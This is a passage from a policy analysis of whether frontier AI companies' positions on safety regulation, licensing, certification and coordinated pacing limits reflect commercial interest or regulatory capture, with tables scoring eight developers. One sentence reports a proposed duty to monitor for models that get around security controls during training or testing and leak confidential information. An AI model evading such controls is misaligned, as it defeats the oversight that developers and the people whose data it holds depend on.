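The incumbents' opposition to SB 1047 counts against the strong version, but by less than it first seems. A company that would welcome a cheap barrier to entry may still fight an expensive one. In the earlier illustration, opposition to one bill lowered the probability of the strong version from 0.30 to 0.20. Suppose the chance that incumbents would then accept a mild law such as SB 53 is 0.6 if they seek rules to exclude rivals, and 0.5 if they don't. Their acceptance raises the probability again, to

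(0.20 × 0.6) ÷ (0.20 × 0.6 + 0.80 × 0.5) = 0.12 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.23.

The inputs are guesses, but the two chances should be close, because a company also has good reason to accept a mild law if it can head off a strict one. OpenAI has openly argued this way, holding up the Illinois law as the model that Massachusetts should follow. Hashim makes a similar charge against Anthropic's draft, which would have overridden state laws and left Congress as the only route to stronger rules. This would be "corrosive" capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, but weak rules are also cheap for newcomers to follow, so it would probably reduce entrenchment.

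Anthropic has supported rules close to its own practice, helped write some of them and spent money on allies. A company seeking an advantage might do all of this, but so might one that sincerely feared the technology. The exemptions in the rules it supported are more informative. SB 53 and the Massachusetts proposal both impose lighter requirements on developers below the revenue threshold. Anthropic backed both with those exemptions in place, though a developer trying to keep startups out would have had reason to oppose them.

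A rule can harm newcomers even if incumbents oppose it. An incumbent may lobby against a rule because it expects to lose money, yet still end up with one fewer competitor. SB 1047 could have deterred a startup that planned to spend just over $100 million on a single model, regardless of Google's position on the bill.

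## Do developers' business models predict where they stand on regulation?

Business models predict developers' positions only loosely. Businesses generally want lighter AI rules than academics, charities and unions do. But among eight leading developers, no commercial trait predicts support for frontier safety rules much better than chance. OpenAI went from opposing such rules to asking for them without much change in how it makes money.

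### Commercial and other explanations

Open weights provide the clearest link between business model and position, because liability for other people's changes to a model threatens open developers most. American Action Forum's *Open Source AI* argued that California's SB 1047 would discourage open releases for this reason. The AI Alliance, a group that includes Meta and IBM, said in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the bill "severely penalizes responsible open-source development."

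Disclosure rules may also mean more new work for open developers. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) found that closed developers shared more about risks and how they reduced them, while several open developers didn't describe the risks of their main models. (AI Alliance members were still more transparent overall than OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, by a median of 12 points.)

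A developer that sells mainly to businesses might support safety rules, because a law makes its promises to those customers more believable. A developer that depends on consumers or advertising might oppose them, because it earns more by releasing new features to as many people as possible. A company that is behind might support rules that slow the leader. A company rich enough to be worth suing might oppose rules that expose it to new lawsuits.

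A company's position may also have little to do with revenue. Its founder may sincerely fear a catastrophe or think such fears are silly, its employees may press it to live up to its stated principles, or it may change course to repair its reputation after an accident.

### How the eight developers make money

Advertising brought in about 98 percent of Meta's revenue in 2024 and about three-quarters of Alphabet's, according to their annual reports. OpenAI's finance chief said in 2024 that about three-quarters of the company's revenue came from consumers, and Anthropic said in 2025 that about 80 percent of its revenue came from businesses. These shares may have shifted since. The table describes the other companies' revenue without figures, and its last column summarizes what each company did about specific rules before August 2026.

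| Developer | Main revenue | Release policy | Position on frontier safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Consumer subscriptions, then businesses | Best models closed; some open-weight models since August 2025 | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Businesses | Closed | Supportive |
| Google | Advertising, then cloud services | Best models closed; smaller ones open-weight | Opposed |
| Meta | Advertising | Open-weight until 2025; leading model closed in 2026 | Opposed |
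| Microsoft | Software and cloud services for businesses | Sells OpenAI's closed models; its own small ones are open-weight | Opposed, with exceptions |
| xAI | Consumer subscriptions; advertising since its 2025 merger with X | Best models closed; some older ones open-weight | Supportive, on one bill |
| Mistral | Businesses and governments | Mostly open-weight | Opposed |
| Cohere | Businesses and governments | Weights often available for noncommercial use | Opposed, on thin evidence |

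Microsoft is hard to place because in 2023 it proposed licensing the most capable models, but it also lobbied against the EU's duties for them. Cohere, a Canadian developer, signed all of Europe's Code of Practice. Its entry is based on a later blog post, which *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) cites as an example of competitors pushing back against the leaders' calls for regulation.

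Cohere's views fit what it sells. In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice*, Gomez (2026) warned governments against renting AI from a handful of centralized providers and recommended models that customers can run themselves, which is Cohere's product. The warning could be right, but it also serves Cohere's commercial interests.

### Hits and misses

In the next table, each commercial explanation predicts a position only for companies with the relevant trait. A company counts as behind if it had never held the top score on Epoch AI's index by the end of 2025. It counts as exposed to liability if it could plausibly have trained a model costing over $100 million, the kind that SB 1047 covered.

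The last column predicts support from companies whose AI leaders had publicly worried about catastrophe, and opposition from those whose leaders had dismissed the idea. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab, signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk has given similar warnings for years. Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Mistral and Cohere have been dismissive.

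| Developer | Open weights: opposes | Business customers: supports | Consumers or advertising: opposes | Behind: supports | Liability: opposes | Leader's stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – | – | Hit | – | Hit | Miss |
| Anthropic | – | Hit | – | – | Miss | Hit |
| Google | – | – | Hit | – | Hit | Miss |
| Meta | Hit | – | Hit | Miss | Hit | Hit |
| Microsoft | – | Miss | – | Miss | Hit | – |
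| xAI | – | – | Miss | Hit | Miss | Hit |
| Mistral | Hit | Miss | – | Miss | – | Hit |
| Cohere | Hit | Miss | – | Miss | – | Hit |
| **Hits** | **3 of 3** | **1 of 4** | **3 of 4** | **1 of 5** | **4 of 6** | **5 of 7** |

Knowing how a company makes money added almost nothing to predicting its position. The three explanations that predict opposition were correct 10 times out of 13, or 77 percent, but six of the eight companies were opponents, so always guessing "opposed" would have been correct 75 percent of the time. The two explanations that predict support were correct 2 times out of 9, or 22 percent, when a quarter of the companies were supporters.

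The scores also depend on the date. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was asking for binding rules, and Google had proposed a certification body and yearly audits. If both count as supporters, the consumer and advertising explanation drops from three correct predictions to one, and liability from four to two. Open weights is still correct wherever it applies, but that now means only Mistral and Cohere, because Meta's leading model is no longer open. The leaders' stated beliefs now match their companies' positions in all seven cases. However, that result depends on counting Google's fairly mild proposal as support, and a chief executive's public statements about risk may themselves be part of the company's lobbying.

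Staff pressure isn't in the table because most companies have employees on both sides of the regulation debate. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. None of those three companies went on to support the bill.

### Four hard cases

xAI is the only hit for the idea that companies want to slow whoever is ahead. When Musk backed SB 1047 in August 2024, xAI was about three months behind the leaders and catching up. In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, he had also signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, which would have suited a company with no model at all. On the other hand, Musk was urging American governors to regulate AI in 2017, when he had no rival AI company to promote. SB 1047 would also have been a clumsy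 way to hold back OpenAI, because xAI's own next models would probably have had the same duties.

OpenAI is the best test of whether revenue explains a position, because its position changed so much. Altman asked Congress for licensing in 2023, but the company opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. In July 2026 it endorsed a Massachusetts bill that lacked the independent testing and civil penalties in the version Anthropic preferred, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A month later it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to watch for models that get around security controls during training or testing and leak other people's confidential information, as 김 (2026) reported in *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?*. By September it was calling for binding national rules, which Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls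 for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) treated as a reversal.

Consumer subscriptions can't explain both OpenAI's opposition and its reversal. The open-weight explanation is even weaker, because OpenAI had begun releasing open models a year before it became more favorable to regulation. The July break-in at Hugging Face is a much more plausible cause. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) and 김 both link the new position to the break-in, and the proposed monitoring duty closely matches what went wrong.

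That doesn't rule out self-interest. OpenAI would presumably have had to improve its monitoring after the break-in anyway, so a law requiring the same of everyone would cost it little extra. An incumbent gains most easily from a rule when its own added cost is near zero. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, interprets the fight differently, as mainly about which government gets to decide. OpenAI was by then promoting "reverse federalism", where states adopt similar rules that later become a national standard, while a political group funded by its president was still trying to override state laws. The company had also begun negotiating over state rules outside frontier safety, such as the California chatbot law described in Forlini (2026), *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*.

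Meta changed its release policy but continued to oppose regulation. For years it was the leading American advocate of open weights, which would explain its resistance to SB 1047. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, and in April 2026 it released a leading model, Muse Spark, without the weights. If openness had been the main reason for its resistance, Meta should have softened. Yet of the five companies that Pielemeier and colleagues compared in November 2026, only Meta rejected review before release, saying that the United States could lose its lead through a delay of "even a month". Its friendliest comment about a safety law, on SB 53, dates from before the change in release policy. Meta's continued dependence on advertising could explain its steady opposition, but so could Zuckerberg's own views, and the evidence fits both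 equally well.

Anthropic supports rules that would bind it. Commercial interests could explain this, since its business customers care about safety and it already does much of what the rules require. They make it harder to explain some of its proposals. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic wants outside assessors assigned to developers at random, which would stop any company, including Anthropic, from picking a friendly one. A company that only wanted a safety label to show customers would have less reason to propose this.

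But Anthropic's safety argument and its commercial interest both favor restricting open weights. Amodei says that a developer can't withdraw or repair a model once its weights are public. Anthropic also sells closed models, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that use of open and closed models in one marketplace shifts with their relative price and capability, which suggests that they compete for the same customers. In 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to restrict exports of some model weights. Since Anthropic doesn't publish its own weights, such a restriction would have had little effect on its business. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called this kind of scrutiny potential regulatory capture, but Anthropic's position on open weights isn't enough to establish whether he is right.

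### What larger studies have found

Consultations let us compare hundreds of positions instead of eight. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analyzes 505 organizations' responses to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI, including 201 from businesses and their associations. Respondents rated the importance of six kinds of mandatory requirement, such as human oversight and record keeping, on a scale from 1 to 5. The estimated average was 4.18 for businesses, 4.54 for academics and 4.72 for nongovernmental organizations. Businesses therefore wanted less regulation than the other two groups but still considered mandatory requirements important.

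Businesses with more at stake may also have wanted less regulation. Their estimated support for regulation fell from 4.4 in countries with the weakest commercial AI sectors to 4.1 in those with the strongest. But technology companies weren't clearly different from other businesses (4.06 versus 4.22, a difference of 0.16). The reported p-value of 0.4 implies a margin of error of very roughly 0.4 points on that difference, so technology companies could have been anywhere from half a point less favorable to regulation than other businesses to slightly more favorable. The consultation also took place before ChatGPT was released, and its questions were about AI in general. It is good evidence that commercial interest shifts average support for regulation, but very weak evidence about which frontier developer will back which bill.

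*The People Have Spoken*, a later study by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), examined 10,068 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. They read 45 closely and used a language model to sort the full set into six outlooks, discarding 485 that were unserious or too vague. They placed OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among the "accelerationists", who want fast development and few rules, and Microsoft among companies that favor voluntary standards and public trust. Anthropic was the most vocal advocate of safety requirements.

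Carvão and colleagues conclude that positions vary "by business model, size, and perceived strategic advantage." Their own examples only partly support this. Amazon sells computing to businesses, as Microsoft does, but sided with Meta. Google relies on advertising but shared some of Microsoft's positions. Venture capital firms, which fund many of the newcomers, were more hostile to regulation than most large companies. The White House requested the companies' advice after ordering the removal of barriers to American AI leadership, so they also had reason to stress what it wanted to hear.

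Data on cited evidence and lobbying budgets don't show whether a company supports or opposes regulation. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, which counts against the idea that they use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material. By the summer of 2025, Meta had spent $13.8 million on lobbying that year and hired 86 lobbyists, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI action plan raises concerns over people rights*, but much of that lobbying could have been about children's safety, privacy or antitrust rather than AI.

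Broader accounts of the industry's behavior disagree. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, classify the ways companies capture AI regulation. They searched news articles about major AI events and found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades, although they have often exploited existing rules. Both could be right if most of the capture Birhane and colleagues describe is "corrosive", meaning that it weakens regulation rather than using it to keep out competitors.

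### Why eight companies can't settle it

All three open-weight developers were opponents before August 2026, but that could easily be luck. Two of the eight companies were supporters during that period, and there are 28 possible pairs among eight companies. Five of the eight kept their best models closed for most of the period, so ten of the 28 pairs include only closed developers. If release policy had no influence, there would still be a 36 percent chance that all three open developers were opponents.

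A trait that only the two supporters shared would be stronger evidence, since the chance of such a match by accident is 1 in 28. But someone who tried six unrelated traits, each found in two companies, would have nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one perfect match by accident. People usually propose these explanations after they know who supported what, which makes a match even easier to find.

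The companies' traits also overlap. Every company that doesn't depend on consumers or advertising sells mainly to businesses, so nobody can tell whether one kind of revenue encourages support for regulation or the other discourages it. All three open-weight developers were also behind the leading developers. Adding more bills wouldn't help much, since one company's positions on similar bills aren't independent. The companies aren't independent of one another either, since Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and several of them belong to the same trade groups.

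### Interest and motive

Commercial interests predict fairly well what companies resist in general, and sometimes which clause they fight hardest, but they poorly predict which developer will support a given safety law. Even when a company's position matches its interests, that doesn't show why the company took the position.

A developer's beliefs can shape both its business model and its position on regulation. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, then started a company that keeps its weights closed and sells mostly to businesses. If they chose that business model to suit their beliefs, it would match their policy positions even if money never influenced those positions. Zuckerberg's confidence in the technology could likewise explain both Meta's years of open releases and its dislike of safety reviews.

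Public positions may also differ from private ones. *AI companies policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), which tracks positions bill by bill, reports the impression that companies oppose regulation even more in private. Most data would count a company as a supporter if it praised a bill in public while its trade group worked to defeat it.

A company's position on regulation is better evidence of its motives when the position burdens the company but not its rivals. Suppose an outside evaluator delayed the release of one of Anthropic's models for two months while OpenAI released a competing one. If Anthropic still wanted mandatory evaluations afterwards, commercial interest would be a much less convincing explanation for its position.

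## Would licensing, certification or agreed limits on AI progress shut out rivals?

Rules that control who may train or release a model could shut out rivals much more easily than the disclosure rules now in force. A newcomer can budget for the cost of disclosure, but it could lose its whole investment if it is refused permission. The small compliance bills in Europe and California are therefore weak evidence of how rules requiring permission would affect newcomers.

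In the earlier example of 20 companies considering a $1 billion entry, a $20 million compliance cost deterred 0.2 of them on average. Suppose instead that a regulator turns away one newcomer in ten after it has spent the full $1 billion. A company then needs an expected profit of $1.11 billion to justify entering, and an average of 1.1 companies stay out. If the regulator decides before the main training run, when the newcomer has spent only $200 million, the same risk of refusal deters an average of 0.2 companies.

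The table runs from the mildest design to the strongest. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

| Design and proposal | Who decides | Who pays | How a newcomer gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification: Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic) | A body that the three companies set up, without government oversight | Probably industry | Meets the body's standards; terms of entry still open |
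| Certification: FARO (Google) | The developer certifies itself to a body that the government supervises | Industry | Certifies its model and undergoes a yearly audit |
| Pre-release approval or blocking (Anthropic) | A new agency | Developers bear at least the cost of preparing for tests | Shows no significant risk of catastrophe |
| Licensing (Microsoft, 2023) | A new regulator | Developers and data-center owners bear at least the cost of qualifying | Gets a license for its model and trains in a licensed data center |
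| Agreed limits (Amodei; Altman and Brockman) | Companies, with government support for some steps | Participants give up faster progress | Depends on whether the limit lets followers catch up |

### Certification

Certification is the mildest design because a developer without a certificate can usually still sell its model. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google called for an American organization, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They were modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms.

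Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They then planned to launch a standards body on their own by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). In late September its enforcement powers were still undecided.

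A voluntary certificate can shut a company out if banks, insurers or government buyers require one. By Menlo's estimates, the three founders had 77 percent of business use in mid-2025, so they would be writing standards for their smaller competitors.

American companies have abused that position before. In 1980 a private fire-safety association was about to allow plastic conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, in its widely used code. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which lost by four votes. The association's rules allowed this, but in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against one of the steel companies.

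Membership fees could also keep newcomers out. As with New York's fee, this would depend on how the members split the cost. If five members split a budget of $200 million a year equally, a newcomer among them would pay $80 million over two years, more than three times the high estimate for complying with today's European and American rules.

Google's proposal keeps a government supervisor. Pielemeier and colleagues describe an industry-funded Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO). A developer would certify its own model before any "significantly more capable" release, and an established audit firm would audit the company once a year, at first mainly to check whether it had followed its own process. A newcomer could probably afford that, but how often it would have to certify depends on which model the new release is compared with. Followers would rarely have to certify anything if the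 comparison is with the best public model, but nearly every startup's first serious model would need certification if it is with the developer's own last model.

### Approval and licensing

Anthropic has proposed an agency with the power to test frontier models and block any that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, though its leaked draft bill gave the final decision to a court. OpenAI wants to build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal testing center, but does not say whether the center should be able to stop a release.

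Letting the government block a model is easier on newcomers than requiring developers to get approval first. A slow agency delays a developer only if the developer needs its approval, and the delay may be longer for companies the agency doesn't know, as in Carpenter's model of drug approval.

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out an approval system for only the largest AI projects. A regulator would have to approve a large training run before it started and the finished model before release. It would then keep monitoring the model. The five main challenges the paper identifies include screening out safe models before they enter the process and keeping the regulatory burden low, both of which matter to newcomers.

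By the arithmetic above, a refusal before training discourages a newcomer much less than one afterwards. But the early decision helps only if it makes a later refusal unlikely. A regulator that approved a training run and then rejected the model on grounds nobody could have foreseen would leave the newcomer with the full risk. *Certified Safe* proposes a system that doesn't exist, so it can't show how many companies would be deterred by requiring approval.

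Microsoft's 2023 blueprint went further and proposed licenses for data centers as well as models. A startup could meet the data-center condition by renting from a licensed cloud company, but the largest cloud companies are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Renting would be convenient, but it would make startups more dependent on the incumbents and their backers. A startup that built its own data center, as Mistral has, would need a license for that too.

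The critics' best precedent comes from credit ratings. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published in September 2026, chief executive Aidan Gomez recalls that in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, chose three agencies whose ratings would count under its capital rules. It never published criteria for others to qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. Those agencies then gave top ratings to subprime mortgage securities, so the closed list had produced neither competition nor safety.

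Gomez leaves out some of the history. The SEC admitted four more agencies in the 1980s and early 1990s, but all four disappeared through mergers. Congress created an open registration process in 2006, and about ten agencies have since qualified, yet the original three still account for more than 90 percent of outstanding ratings. Investors may have preferred those three anyway, but if decades of protection gave them their advantage, an AI license could entrench its first holders long after legislators had opened it to everyone.

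### Agreed limits on progress

Limits on capability would be the most restrictive, because they would cap how good any participant's models could become. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that their governments then seek a wider deal with authoritarian states. He acknowledged that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Altman, Hassabis and Musk welcomed the call for a slowdown. In November, Amodei proposed legislation with five principles, including a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

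On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but criticized the proposed measure, how well a model predicts text, because he thought it missed much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game.

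A ceiling on AI capability binds the leaders first, as supporters can reply to the charge of entrenchment, but a limit on the speed of progress does not. Suppose the leader scores 174 on Epoch AI's index, the record in November, and an entrant scores 167. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the entrant is six months behind. If everyone agrees to stop at 174 for a year, the entrant catches up in six months. If everyone agrees to gain no more than 7 points a year, the entrant stays 7 points behind for as long as the agreement lasts, which at the slower pace is a full year's progress.

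AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability. This is closer to a ceiling. Under a ceiling, incumbents would still have better-known products and far more customers. They might also get past it first, especially if their own safety teams had defined what counts as an adequate safeguard.

Gomez calls such an arrangement a cartel, and the economics partly supports the term. Frontier developers compete largely by spending on better models. At OpenAI's 2025 rate of spending on research and development, a pact that let it spend 10 percent less without losing ground would save it $1.9 billion a year, more than the newcomer's entire two-year budget. In an ordinary market, a rival would exploit that cut by moving faster, but here the rivals would have promised not to. Amodei writes that coordination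 would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage," a prospect that would reassure participants but worry outsiders.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic proposed a slowdown while it was winning the race. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is too mild a word because big business created the rules in the first place. Authorship is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't show whom a limit would hurt. Musk's support suggests that a limit might not always hurt entrants, since xAI has fallen behind the three leading developers and a ceiling would help it catch up.

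The best argument for coordination is that a developer that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't. If slower progress is safer, a limit has to bind several companies at once. A law could do this without requiring competitors to negotiate the limit among themselves, but the US government has shown little interest in writing one. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment on September 29 that leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to impose sanctions. Such a weak commitment is unlikely to shut out rivals, but it also does little to limit AI progress.

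### Do the companies need an antitrust exemption?

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to improve products more slowly would be an obvious target. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff sought a narrower one. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had at one point secured its inclusion in the annual defense bill. No exemption appears to have been in force by early December.

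The request has critics in both parties. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until Washington shows real leadership. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal antitrust agency, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests can be consistent, because a company that wants binding rules may still need protection while it waits for them. But a company that wanted only to share safety information wouldn't need a broad exemption.

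Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of an antitrust case may also discourage joint safety tests, information sharing and pooled resources, even when they would clearly help. An article in the legal publication Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy an antitrust exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

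Those activities are much easier to defend than a pause. Google can tell OpenAI that a certain kind of attack defeats its safeguards, and both can go on competing as hard as before. But if they agree not to release better models until June, customers lose access to those models in the meantime. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

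In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* put the question to antitrust experts from across the political spectrum. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One said industries had long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that a 1978 Supreme Court decision may bar courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. That decision struck down a ban on competitive bidding that an engineers' society had defended as protecting the public.

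The Chamber is a business lobby and gave no count of the answers, so the answers are useful mainly for their reasoning. They suggest that companies could cooperate in many of the ways Felstead wants under existing law, but they are less encouraging for anyone who thinks a pause is essential.

### Is FINRA a good model?

FINRA hasn't closed brokerage to small firms. About nine in ten of its members are small, and its board reserves seats for them. The number of member firms fell from about 5,000 in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023. The fixed costs of FINRA's rules may have contributed, but those years also included a financial crisis, a collapse in trading commissions and many mergers. Without a comparable group of brokers outside FINRA, the count can't show how much of the fall its rules caused.

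The differences between FINRA and the planned Standards Authority are more informative. FINRA can't simply turn away a qualified competitor, because its admission standards are published and applicants can appeal to the SEC, which also reviews FINRA's rules. The AI companies' plan in September had no government overseer. FINRA also has thousands of members, none of which could easily run it for its own benefit, whereas three companies are designing the Standards Authority. FINRA's example is therefore a decent argument for supervised self-regulation, but it only weakly supports the body the companies now plan.

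In an older case, the New York Stock Exchange, a securities self-regulator, ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to firms owned by Harold Silver, a Texas dealer who was not a member, and refused to explain why. Silver sued under antitrust law and won in the Supreme Court in 1963. An antitrust exemption covering the Standards Authority's decisions about membership or certification could deny an AI startup that remedy.

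### Which features would lower the risk?

Safety and competition don't have to conflict, as Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* argues, but each protection for newcomers has a drawback.

| Feature | How it would help newcomers | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria and a deadline, after which the developer may go ahead | Prevents a closed list and an endless wait | A slow regulator could let a dangerous model through |
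| A decision before the main training run, which stands unless later tests reveal a new danger | Puts less money at risk | The regulator knows less when it decides |
| Fees in proportion to revenue | Removes most of the entry charge | The biggest payers may expect more influence |
| No votes for competitors, and a right of appeal to a court | Prevents another conduit vote | Fewer people with current technical knowledge |
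| A ceiling instead of a speed limit | Lets followers catch up | More developers reach dangerous capabilities |
| A narrow antitrust exemption that lists the permitted conduct and expires | Keeps most legal remedies available | May not cover a coordinated pause |
| Lighter duties for models well behind the best public one | Spares most newcomers | A model that is behind can still be dangerous |

The last feature is the hardest to get right. Thresholds based on training compute identify followers poorly. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that companies were already improving models by having them reason for longer instead of making the original training run bigger. Anthropic has since advanced the frontier with models below the American threshold. A capability test would work better, but someone has to run it before any weights are public.

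The government could pay for the tests, so that newcomers are spared the cost but still tested. The Future Society estimates that evaluating one of the largest models costs about $1.1 million. At that rate, testing four models a year for each of ten small developers would cost about $44 million a year.
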